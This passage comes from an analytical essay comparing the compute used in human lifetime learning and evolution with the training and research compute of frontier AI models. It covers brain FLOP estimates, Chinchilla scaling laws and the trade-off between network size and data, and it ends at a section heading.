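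*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also uses 10^15 FLOP/s as a benchmark to estimate how many digital minds could exist. It mentions other methods, such as allowing one FLOP each time a neuron could fire, but follows Carlsmith rather than choosing among them. The forum essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from Carlsmith's spike count and argues for modest reductions. Reducing the estimate by one order of magnitude would give 10^14 FLOP/s, the figure Byrnes uses, and a 1,000-fold gap.

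So the published versions agree mainly because they share a source. Carlsmith was not very confident in 10^15, and their agreement is no reason to be more confident than he was.

### Which "few orders of magnitude" is safe

The evidence is weak for the common claim that a person's lifetime learning compute and a frontier model's training compute differ by only a few orders of magnitude, if "a few" means two, give or take one. The probability that the gap falls in that range is 56% using the narrower spread above and about a third using a spread closer to Carlsmith's.

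A 10^26 run probably used more compute than a person does while growing up. The probability is 94% using the narrower spread and 75% using Carlsmith's numbers.

The most robust claim is that a run of 10^26 FLOP used no more than about 10,000 times the human total, which has a probability of between 85% and 94%. The gap would be a factor of a million only if a computer could match the brain with 10^11 FLOP/s, which is one operation per neuron per second. Hardly any estimates of the brain's computation based on its cells are that low. People who say that AI training uses millions of times more compute than a child's learning are probably thinking of energy or words, where the differences are that large or close to it.

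This limit assumes that human learning is computed in a brain-like way. An algorithm that uses much less compute, of the sort Byrnes expects, would lower the human total and could push the gap past 10,000. The limit also rises as training runs get larger. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the same brain estimates allow a gap of 100,000.

### Two meanings of "closing the gap"

Once training runs use more compute than a human lifetime, further growth in training compute widens the gap with the brain instead of narrowing it, as it did when they used less. If training compute kept growing at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, the gap would grow tenfold about every 17 months.

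The forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* (Nesov, 2026) projects that training the largest models will take 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. With a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 1,300, 20,000 and 220,000 times the compute of a person's lifetime learning. Nesov made these projections before he lowered his estimates in response to Anthropic's statement, so they may be too high. Even at the projected 2031 compute, the break-even brain estimate would be 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Dettmers's figure is higher, so by that estimate the person would still use more compute than the model.

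Better algorithms, by contrast, narrow the gap for any fixed level of ability, because they reduce the compute needed to reach it. If that compute falls to a third each year, the rate Alexander reports, matching a model that took 100 lifetimes to train would take about 33 lifetimes a year later and about one after a little over four years. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen from about 20 lifetimes in March 2023 to about a third of a lifetime by December 2026.

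GPT-4's abilities differ from those of a child or an adult, so training it with a third of a human lifetime's compute would not mean that a machine now learns better than a child. GPT-4 could recite facts from thousands of subjects, but it could not do most jobs. A fair test would choose an ability that people acquire and track the least training compute needed to produce it in a model.

Companies use better algorithms mostly to build more capable models, and they increase training compute at the same time. Grok 4 shows why the two trends should be distinguished. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any previous model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. On Epoch's central estimates, Grok 4 used 500 human lifetimes of compute and Opus 4 used 150,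 but the two models had roughly the same ability.

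## What each total leaves out

The estimate of 500 human lifetimes for Grok 4's training compute covers the finished model but none of the experiments xAI ran while designing it. The usual human total of 10^24 FLOP counts only what the brain does after birth. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that gave the newborn's brain its layout, ways of learning and drives. Including evolution and the design experiments could raise the human total by 17 orders of magnitude, but the machine total by only one or two.

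### How much computing went into evolution

Cotra's forecast included an estimate for all of animal evolution, which she used as a soft upper limit. If engineers search for a design at least as efficiently as natural selection does, they shouldn't need more compute than evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. On average about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and a typical one had the nervous system of a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s:

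10^16 s × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Nearly all of this comes from the size of the population. A single line of descent, with one ancestor alive at a time, would come to far less. If our ancestors' brains ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the usual human figure, for the last 10 million years, the total would be about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Including earlier ancestors, which had smaller brains, might double or triple that. The other animals matter too, because natural selection also depends on the ones that die without reproducing. But intelligence had little to do with whether most of those worms survived, so 10^41 seems a generous estimate of what it took to evolve a human brain.

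Critics have mostly argued that rerunning evolution would take more than 10^41 FLOP. Nuño Sempere pointed out that the animals would also need a simulated world to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that a billion years on hardware that can run the video game Minecraft would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a billion years on a computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would add 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. A blogger called Meandering Moose wanted to simulate the atoms as well, and reached 10^60 FLOP by assuming 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplying by a million to cover everything else, and allowing one FLOP per atom per second. That figure is for copying a planet, which is a different task from finding a brain design.

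Ege Erdil started from energy instead. He treated the Earth as a computer supplied with 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for about 10^47 bit erasures a year by Landauer's principle. He then lowered this by 11 orders of magnitude because a FLOP erases many bits, physical systems waste energy, evolution used only part of the supply, and the Earth is warmer than the 3 kelvin he had first assumed. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rates at which a human brain and a human body turn energy into computation. They got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure, and took the lower one as their best upper limit.

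There is also a selection effect: observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so the Earth may have been very lucky. Erdil thought this could raise the requirement by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. But he argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years. Under the model he used, the last very unlikely step should have come about 300 million years ago, before those abilities developed, so no correction would be needed.

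These revisions partly concern different quantities: the compute that evolution actually used and the compute that engineers would need for something similar. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 3% in his own version of the forecast because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. An animal's survival provides a single, noisy signal about its whole design, while gradient descent computes a separate correction for every parameter.

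### Whether evolution was pretraining

Some people explain the gap between brains and machines by arguing that evolution pretrained the brain and childhood is only fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a capable model to a particular job. A child would then learn from few examples for the same reason a pretrained language model can. It would also be a mistake to compare the 10^24 FLOP of a person's fine-tuning with a machine's whole training, because that would leave out the person's pretraining, the 10^41 FLOP of evolution.

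The trouble is that a pretrained model passes on its weights, and the human genome has no room for them. It contains about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, so it can store two bits:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes

10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10^14 bits

Storing the strength of every synapse would take almost 80,000 times as much space as the genome has, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. Even DeepSeek-V3, at 8 bits for each of its 671 billion parameters, would fill about 900 genomes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. DNA can hold rules for growing and wiring a brain, but not the strength of each connection.

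Evolution also discards what each animal learns, because an animal's synapses die with it and its experience does not rewrite the genes it passes on. In pretraining, by contrast, each batch of text updates the weights left by the previous batch. Evolution is more like a company that trains an enormous number of models from scratch, deletes all their weights, and keeps only the training code of those that did best.

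So evolution looks more like a search over architectures, learning rules and rewards. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's version of this view. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts out rather like an untrained network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards. Survival and reproduction would be useless as rewards, because an animal would usually die before it learned anything from them. Evolution instead built in rewards that come earlier, for food, warmth, play, exploration and attention to faces. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

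If this is right, the steering subsystem should need more specialised parts than the cortex does. The essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That finding fits Byrnes's theory, but it could also fit many others, and the essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

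A small innate bias can greatly reduce how much an infant has to learn. In a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues (also discussed in Asterisk), an infant begins with little more than a detector for one thing making another move. Things that move other things are usually hands, so the infant can use the detector to identify hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then use hands to learn where a face is looking, and use gaze to tell what an adult is paying attention to. The genome needs to specify only the motion detector and an interest in faces.

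I don't think the genomic bottleneck settles how much evolution contributed, because it limits how much information the genome can carry, but not how useful that information is or how much computing it took to find. Similarly, the code for training a language model is tiny compared with the finished weights, yet researchers needed decades to develop it. Nobody knows whether a few megabytes describing a good learning rule and good rewards might reduce the experience a child needs by a factor of ten or a factor of a million.

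### Learning before birth

A genome too small to store a trained network could still contain instructions for training one. Before a mouse opens its eyes, about two weeks after birth, cells in its retina fire spontaneously in waves that spread through a relay station in the brain to the visual cortex. The waves become more detailed as the animal develops, and the connections between neurons change in response to them. Compact instructions can therefore generate a large amount of training data, and evolution has had a very long time to tune the instructions.

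Pretraining on retinal waves seems a good reply to the claim that the genome is too small to allow any pretraining, but it is a weaker explanation of why machines need so much more data. A brain can't learn much from waves generated by a short program beyond what is already implicit in the program, and it can't learn English from them. It is also unclear whether the waves do anything that ordinary sights couldn't. The direct test would be to replace them with natural images, which is hard because the retina keeps producing waves.

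Retinal waves might matter mainly by helping learning start reliably. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly found that his simulation of the visual cortex learned nothing unless the pathway that locates objects trained before the pathway that identifies them. He used no retinal waves, but the result shows that a simple instruction about timing can determine whether a network learns at all.

The argument about retinal waves has little effect on the compute total. The growing brain does this computing itself, and counting from conception adds only about 2% to a lifetime. Evolution contributed the instructions, so its 10^41 FLOP is still the compute used in a search.

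### What people get from other people

A student can learn calculus in a year because Newton, Leibniz and their successors spent much longer working it out. The student's 10^24 FLOP doesn't include their thinking. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used a full lifetime's 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 10^35 FLOP, though only a tiny part of that went into anything a student reads.

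Language models also inherit human culture, because people wrote most of their training text. No training total includes the computation done by the writers' brains either, so it seems reasonable to leave culture out of both totals for these models.

The comparison is less fair to a system like AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and no human games. A professional player has studied openings and tactics that other players refined over centuries. AlphaGo Zero needed some of its 5 million games to rediscover what the professional had studied, so comparing the number of games makes people look more efficient than they are.

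The human example also depends on culture. It suggests that 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce an educated adult with teachers, books and other people to learn from, and a child who grew up without them would learn much less. This doesn't weaken the argument much when it is applied to AI, because a machine can also be given books to learn from.

### The research behind a final run

A final training run also depends on work that its total leaves out. Developers run experiments at small scale, test ideas that fail, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided the money they spent on compute for research and development:

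| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public, but the cost of their final runs is estimated from the FLOP for each model, the price of chip time and how busy the chips were. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs depends heavily on its video models. Without them the share would be around 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes video research.

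Research has kept its large share since then. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

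Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, for the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of research compute and AI-driven research took about 12%. Neither figure gives the share used for final runs, and one week would be a poor guide to that share because it depends on whether a big run is under way.

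Suppose a final run takes 10^26 FLOP and accounts for 10% of the spending behind it. If a dollar buys the same amount of arithmetic in research as in training, the full total is:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 0.10 = 10^27 FLOP

But Denain and Wu warn that a dollar spent on research usually buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on the final training run. Experiments fail, and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or set up the next job. If research chips do half as much arithmetic per dollar, the other 90% of the money pays for 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the total is 5.5 × 10^26. Including research therefore raises the compute gap from 100 lifetimes to between 550 and 1,000. If the final run's share of spending were 22.6%, as at MiniMax, the gap would rise to at most about 440.

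Counting chips gives a much larger figure, because it covers everything a company investigates in a year and not one model's share. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s. If they ran for a year at a fifth of their 16-bit peak, they would do:

9 × 10^5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.2 × 3.2 × 10^7 s ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP

That is 6,000 lifetimes. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, all the earlier years together would add only a third of the latest year's compute.

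Experiments are also part of why final runs can stay small. Barnett (2025) notes that researchers need compute to find and test more efficient training algorithms. A company can therefore use more compute for research and less for the final run, so Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models is consistent with a very large research programme.

### Learning from a larger model

With distillation, some of the compute behind a model's abilities is counted in another model's total. A developer has a strong "teacher" model produce answers and trains a smaller "student" on them, which can give the student abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from raw text. By Anthropic's account, which Denain and Wu cite, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

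Generating the answers takes little compute. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 series has 450 billion active parameters. If the teacher were that size and each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, generating all 13 million exchanges would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter for each token. Training the teacher would have taken about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3,000 times as much, so it would account for almost all of the omitted compute. A developer that had its teacher write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text would use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is not negligible but is still a small part of a frontier run.

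It isn't obvious how much of the teacher model's training compute to include in the student's total. Including all of it makes sense for someone who wants to know what it took to make the student from scratch. But a teacher may have a dozen students and millions of paying users, so adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same run many times. Human teachers raise the same problem, and nobody adds a schoolteacher's lifetime compute to each pupil's total.

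Copying other companies hasn't removed the need for research. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from companies ahead of them.

### Which totals to compare

The choice of totals can reverse the result. The table uses Cotra's figure for evolution. For AI, it uses the compute for either one model or a year of research across the industry. For the industry total, I assume the five largest developers together had 8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI thinks likely for the end of 2025, and used half of them for research at a fifth of peak speed.

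| Human side | Machine side | Machine total ÷ human total |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, 10^24 | Final run, 10^26 | 100 |
| One lifetime, 10^24 | Final run and its share of research, 10^27 | 1,000 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | Final run, 10^26 | 10^-15 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | A year of the industry's research, 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^-13 |

The second and third rows each include the design work on one side only. Comparing a childhood with a company's whole research budget counts the research behind the model but leaves out the evolution behind the brain. Saying that evolution makes a 10^26 run look tiny is the opposite mistake, because it counts evolution but leaves out the research.

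Comparing a lifetime with a final run is fair if the question is how much computing it takes to produce a capable adult or a capable model from a finished design. The designs needn't be equally good, and part of the factor of 100 may reflect a better learning rule or better rewards in the brain. The ratio is still meaningful, since a better design is what researchers would hope to find, but the human example doesn't show how much computing it would take to find one.

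Comparing evolution with the research programme better suits a question about that compute. In this comparison, the machine side uses trillions of times less compute, and none of the serious revisions changes which side is larger. Lowering evolution's total to 2 × 10^40 FLOP makes almost no difference. The two sides would be roughly equal only if evolution's total counted a single line of descent, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP or a few times that, but this would leave out the competition that selection depends on.

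I would still be careful about concluding that researchers are trillions of times better than evolution at producing intelligence. Unlike evolution, they were aiming for intelligence, and they haven't reproduced everything a person can do. They also started with working brains, which evolution had already produced. The lifetimes of 10,000 researchers come to 10^28 FLOP, about as much as the chips did in a year.

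## How brains and models divide their compute between size and data

Training compute depends on network size multiplied by data, so a small network trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a huge network trained on very little. Language models tend to be smaller networks than the human brain and to learn from much more data.

### The same total in two designs

Suppose that each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, and that a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP follows the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. The number of tokens is then:

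10^24 FLOP ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 tokens

Spread over 30 years, this is about one token per second. A token here means one pass of activity through the whole network, followed by a small adjustment to every synapse. Few of these tokens could be words. Frank (2023) gives a lower bound of 30 million words heard by age 20, excluding reading. At 0.75 words per token, that is 40 million tokens, or less than 4% of the total.

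A compute-optimal language model, one that predicts text as well as possible for its FLOP budget, gets about 20 tokens per parameter. With the same budget:

10^24 FLOP = 6 × N × 20N, so N ≈ 9.1 × 10^10 parameters

This model would train on 1.8 × 10^12 tokens. The brain has about 1,600 times as many parameters and gets about 1/1,600 as much data.

The rate of one token per second is calculated from the brain estimate and the number of synapses, not measured from human experience. At 10^13 FLOP/s it would be one token every 90 seconds, and at 10^17 about 110 every second. The brain also uses only some of its synapses at any moment. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, about a tenth of them receive one in any tenth of a second. Including only those synapses, as the formula includes only the active experts in a mixture-of-experts model, gives 15 trillion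 parameters and 11 billion tokens, which is still less than one token per thousand parameters.

### The Chinchilla formula

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the pretraining loss, L:

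L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for too small a network, and B/D^β the penalty for too little data.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it did better than Gopher on a large range of tests. Its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so it is an example of compute-optimal design at a little over half the learning compute of a human lifetime.

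The published formula contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the original team's other methods pointed to 20. The corrected formula agrees with those methods:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

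The two exponents are almost equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant as budgets grow. But the ratio is still uncertain at today's scale. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data.

### What the formula predicts for a brain-sized network

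Putting both designs into the corrected formula gives:

| | Brain's split | Compute-optimal split |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 150 trillion | 91 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.000007 | 20 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.006 | 0.074 |
| Penalty for limited data | 1.024 | 0.068 |
| Predicted loss | 2.85 | 1.96 |

A loss of 2.85 means that the network's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about 17 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.96 is equivalent to a choice among about seven.

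The brain's split is a very inefficient use of a fixed FLOP budget. Halving the number of synapses and doubling the data would raise the size penalty by about 0.0015 but lower the data penalty by 0.23. According to the formula, a model with 360 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens could perform as well as the brain's split using 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/65,000 of the compute.

But a brain can't exchange synapses for data in this way, because doubling its data would mean doubling the years it spends growing up. For 1.1 billion tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a network of only 56 million parameters, with a predicted loss of 3.82. Enlarging that network to 150 trillion parameters lowers the predicted loss to 2.85. The extra synapses use energy but don't require more years of growing up, so a very large network is a sensible choice when lifespan limits the data.

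The formula also implies that the first trillion parameters provide most of this benefit. A network of that size would reach a loss of 2.87 on the same data, so the other 149 trillion would lower the loss by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for tissue that uses so much energy, which is a reason to doubt that the formula describes brains.

The formula is also hard to trust here because the brain is far outside the range of the original experiments. It has about 9,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters, and its 1.1 billion tokens are fewer than the smallest dataset contained. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because the formula fitted them badly. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. The brain's ratio of tokens to synapses is more than 50,000 times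 lower than 0.4. Even at ordinary ratios, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further it extrapolates in compute.

The formula may also have the wrong form. It adds the two penalties together, so it predicts that a shortage of data hurts large and small models equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million different tokens and found that the shortage hurt larger models more. An ordinary language model the size of a brain might therefore do even worse than 2.85.

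The prediction seems much too pessimistic for a brain. A language model with 360 million parameters can't do most of what an adult can do, so a person must be getting far more from 10^24 FLOP than the formula predicts. The formula describes one family of networks learning to predict web text, and a different learning method or different data could change every number in it.

### Whether a synapse is worth one parameter

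The split also depends on treating a synapse as a parameter. A synapse that stores about 4.7 bits holds only two to four times less information than an 8-bit or 16-bit parameter. But a synapse can change quickly and slowly at the same time, while an ordinary parameter stays fixed once training ends. Computation in dendrites could also make each synapse equivalent to more parameters. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* uses one parameter per synapse as a "probably conservative baseline", but calls the true figure unclear.

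*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimates a lower total of 10 trillion to 30 trillion parameters for the whole brain. It assumes only 1,000 synapses per neuron in the cortex, and it counts the cerebellum as at most 1 trillion parameters because most neurons there have only about five synapses each. The essay also compares parts of the brain with models that do similar jobs. It gives the main language areas 400 billion to 700 billion parameters, close to the 540 billion of PaLM, a Google language model of the time. One parameter per synapse seemed about right because the essay rated such models as roughly as good at language as people.

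Hearing gives a very different answer. The essay allots 700 billion to 1 trillion parameters to the auditory cortex, but OpenAI's Whisper, with around a billion parameters, transcribes speech almost as well as a person. On that comparison, one parameter is worth hundreds of synapses. Neither comparison is very reliable, since the auditory cortex does much more than transcribe speech, and people use much more of the brain than two language areas when they talk.

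The conclusion that the brain is oversized would hold even if this exchange rate were far off, as the table shows. Every row uses a total of 10^24 FLOP.

| Synapses per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 0.00000007 |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 0.000007 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 0.07 |
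| 1,600 | 9 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^12 | about 20 |

The brain's split between size and data would be compute-optimal only if 1,600 synapses were equivalent to one parameter. This ratio doesn't affect the compute gap, because the brain's total of 10^24 FLOP comes from the estimate of its FLOP per second and the length of childhood. But if synapses turned out to be much more complicated than parameters, a computer would probably need more FLOP to imitate them, and the estimate would have to rise.

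### Experiments with oversized models

AI developers may soon also have to train networks that are large for their data, because pretraining compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the supply of web text only about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme version of this problem. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on a dataset of 200 million tokens. The largest was 140 times the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much data.

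With standard settings, the large models overfitted, meaning they learned the training text too closely and got worse at predicting new text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter towards zero, fixed this. At up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models were consistently better. Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, helped even more. Kim and colleagues estimate that with unlimited compute, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best recipe.

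Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger saving in data. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched the performance that a standard model would normally need 1 billion tokens to reach.

A developer with limited data can also train a small model on the same text many times. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, then compared this approach with using a larger model. One test used 500 million tokens of unique text and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes through the data, while their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted text better, with uncertainty equivalent to choosing among about 18 equally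 likely tokens instead of 20.

Even this advice stops working as compute grows. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on 100 million tokens. The loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP and was expected to rise with more compute. Adjusting weight decay and the size of the training steps for each model, and adding ensembles, reduced the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to below 3.20 with ten times as much.

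These results support the idea that a large network can make up for some missing data if something stops it from memorising. But the experiments were very small. A run of 10^20 FLOP uses a ten-thousandth of the compute of a human lifetime. Even the Q Labs ensemble also had about 750 times as many tokens per parameter as the brain.

The savings in data also took a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues' largest model made eight passes through its 200 million tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, over 1,000 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for that much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, training on five times as much data takes about 25 times as much compute, because the model grows as well, so using more data takes much less compute when that data is available.

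### Whether size explains how little data people need

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes a good part of people's ability to learn from little data to the size of their brains. It compares the brain with Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters. At one parameter per synapse, the brain is 15 times larger. The essay argues that a limited lifespan pushed the brain to a "wildly off-Chinchilla" design, with a huge network and little data.

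The essay applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system, and the essay suggests that the network's small size is a major reason the system needs so much experience.

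By the Chinchilla formula, though, size can explain only a small part of the difference. To match the compute-optimal model's loss of 1.96, even an infinitely large network would need 2.4 × 10^11 tokens, only 7.5 times fewer than the 1.8 × 10^12 in the compute-optimal design. Savings in the experiments were similar, at about five to ten times. Yet Frank puts the difference in language input between people and language models at three to five orders of magnitude. The essay also credits the brain with a learning procedure suited to little data, and that procedure would have to account for most of the difference.

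Byrnes accepts that it is consistent to describe the brain as a 100-trillion-parameter language model, but he doesn't believe the description. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life, that they learn to predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. He says he has further reasons from neuroscience but doesn't give them. These differences make it risky to apply a language-model formula to a brain, but he doesn't show which of them save data, or whether they need a large network to work.

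*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* considers both possibilities and also leans towards a different scaling law for brains, in which data matter less. One of its arguments is that small mammals probably see and hear about as much as people do, yet evolution kept enlarging the visual and auditory parts of the brain. If extra synapses were almost useless without extra data, natural selection should not have kept adding them. This is suggestive, although a larger visual cortex might also help an animal in ways that have little to do with learning.

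### Gwern's proposal

If a large network could save compute as well as data, AI developers would have reason to copy the brain's split between size and data. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that this may be possible. Developers would train extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with a learning rate so high that each training step changes the parameters a lot. Small steps let a network settle into the nearest solution, which may depend on memorised details. Large steps would push it out of such solutions until it reached one that works more generally. The network would perform badly until late in training and would retain few of its examples, which Gwern connects with people forgetting their early childhood.

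Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" but suggests a practical test. A developer could train a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and then give it arithmetic problems and images designed to fool neural networks. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run, though it would need a great deal of memory.

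The recent experiments partly support the claim about data, since large networks did learn more from limited text. They are less encouraging about compute, because the networks saved data by using more compute. But the experiments didn't use the learning rates Gwern has in mind, so they are not a direct test.

### Cannell's model

Jacob Cannell, a forum writer on AI and neuroscience, proposed in 2022 that the ability of a brain or an artificial network depends mainly on its total training compute, and that the split between size and data hardly matters as long as it is reasonably efficient. He ranked 17 systems by training compute, including the worm *C. elegans* at 10^11 operations, a honey bee at 10^17, a raven at 2 × 10^22, GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 and a human at 10^25. He expected AI to become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, based on the growth of training runs.

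Cannell's estimate of human lifetime compute is ten times the usual one, and he also counts data differently. He measures both storage and experience in bits, and counts all sensory input as experience. This gives a human about 10 bits of data for each bit of storage and Chinchilla about 5, so the two ratios are similar. The brain seems short of data for its size only if a second of sight and sound counts as one token. Gwern objects that raw sensory bits mean little because most of them are predictable, and that an image usually contains no more information than a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If so, the right ratio is somewhere between Cannell's and the one based on synapses and tokens.

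Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with equal total compute, which shows that the split between size and data can matter a good deal. Cannell assumed an efficient split, so this doesn't refute him, but it limits what can be inferred about the compute gap from his ranking. The ranking also depends on judgements about how clever a raven is compared with a program that plays Minecraft. Even if those judgements are right, a pattern that spans 14 orders of magnitude is too coarse to show whether matching a person takes one human lifetime of compute or a hundred.

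## Whether a small gap means the brain learns only a little more efficiently

If the usual brain estimate is right, training a large model in 2026 takes about a hundred human lifetimes of compute. A hundred is a small number in a field where estimates for the brain alone differ by a factor of ten million. Some people infer that the brain's way of learning can't be much better than the methods AI companies already have. Set out in steps, the argument is:

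1. The totals, about 10^24 FLOP for a person and 10^26 for a model, are roughly right.
2. The person and the model end up with comparable abilities.
3. The ratio of the totals therefore measures how much more efficiently the brain learns.
4. That ratio is small, or it is shrinking.

The totals are uncertain, but another part of the argument is weaker. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith warns that even if his figure is correct, creating and training a system with the right software would be a substantial further challenge.

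Whether a factor of 100 in compute is small depends on the budget of whoever is paying for it. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a third of its peak, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million and 10^26 about $170 million. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability is shrinking, but the ratio of the largest training runs to a human lifetime of learning is not.

The claims about comparable ability and about what the ratio measures are harder to defend.

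### Whether a person and a model end up equally able

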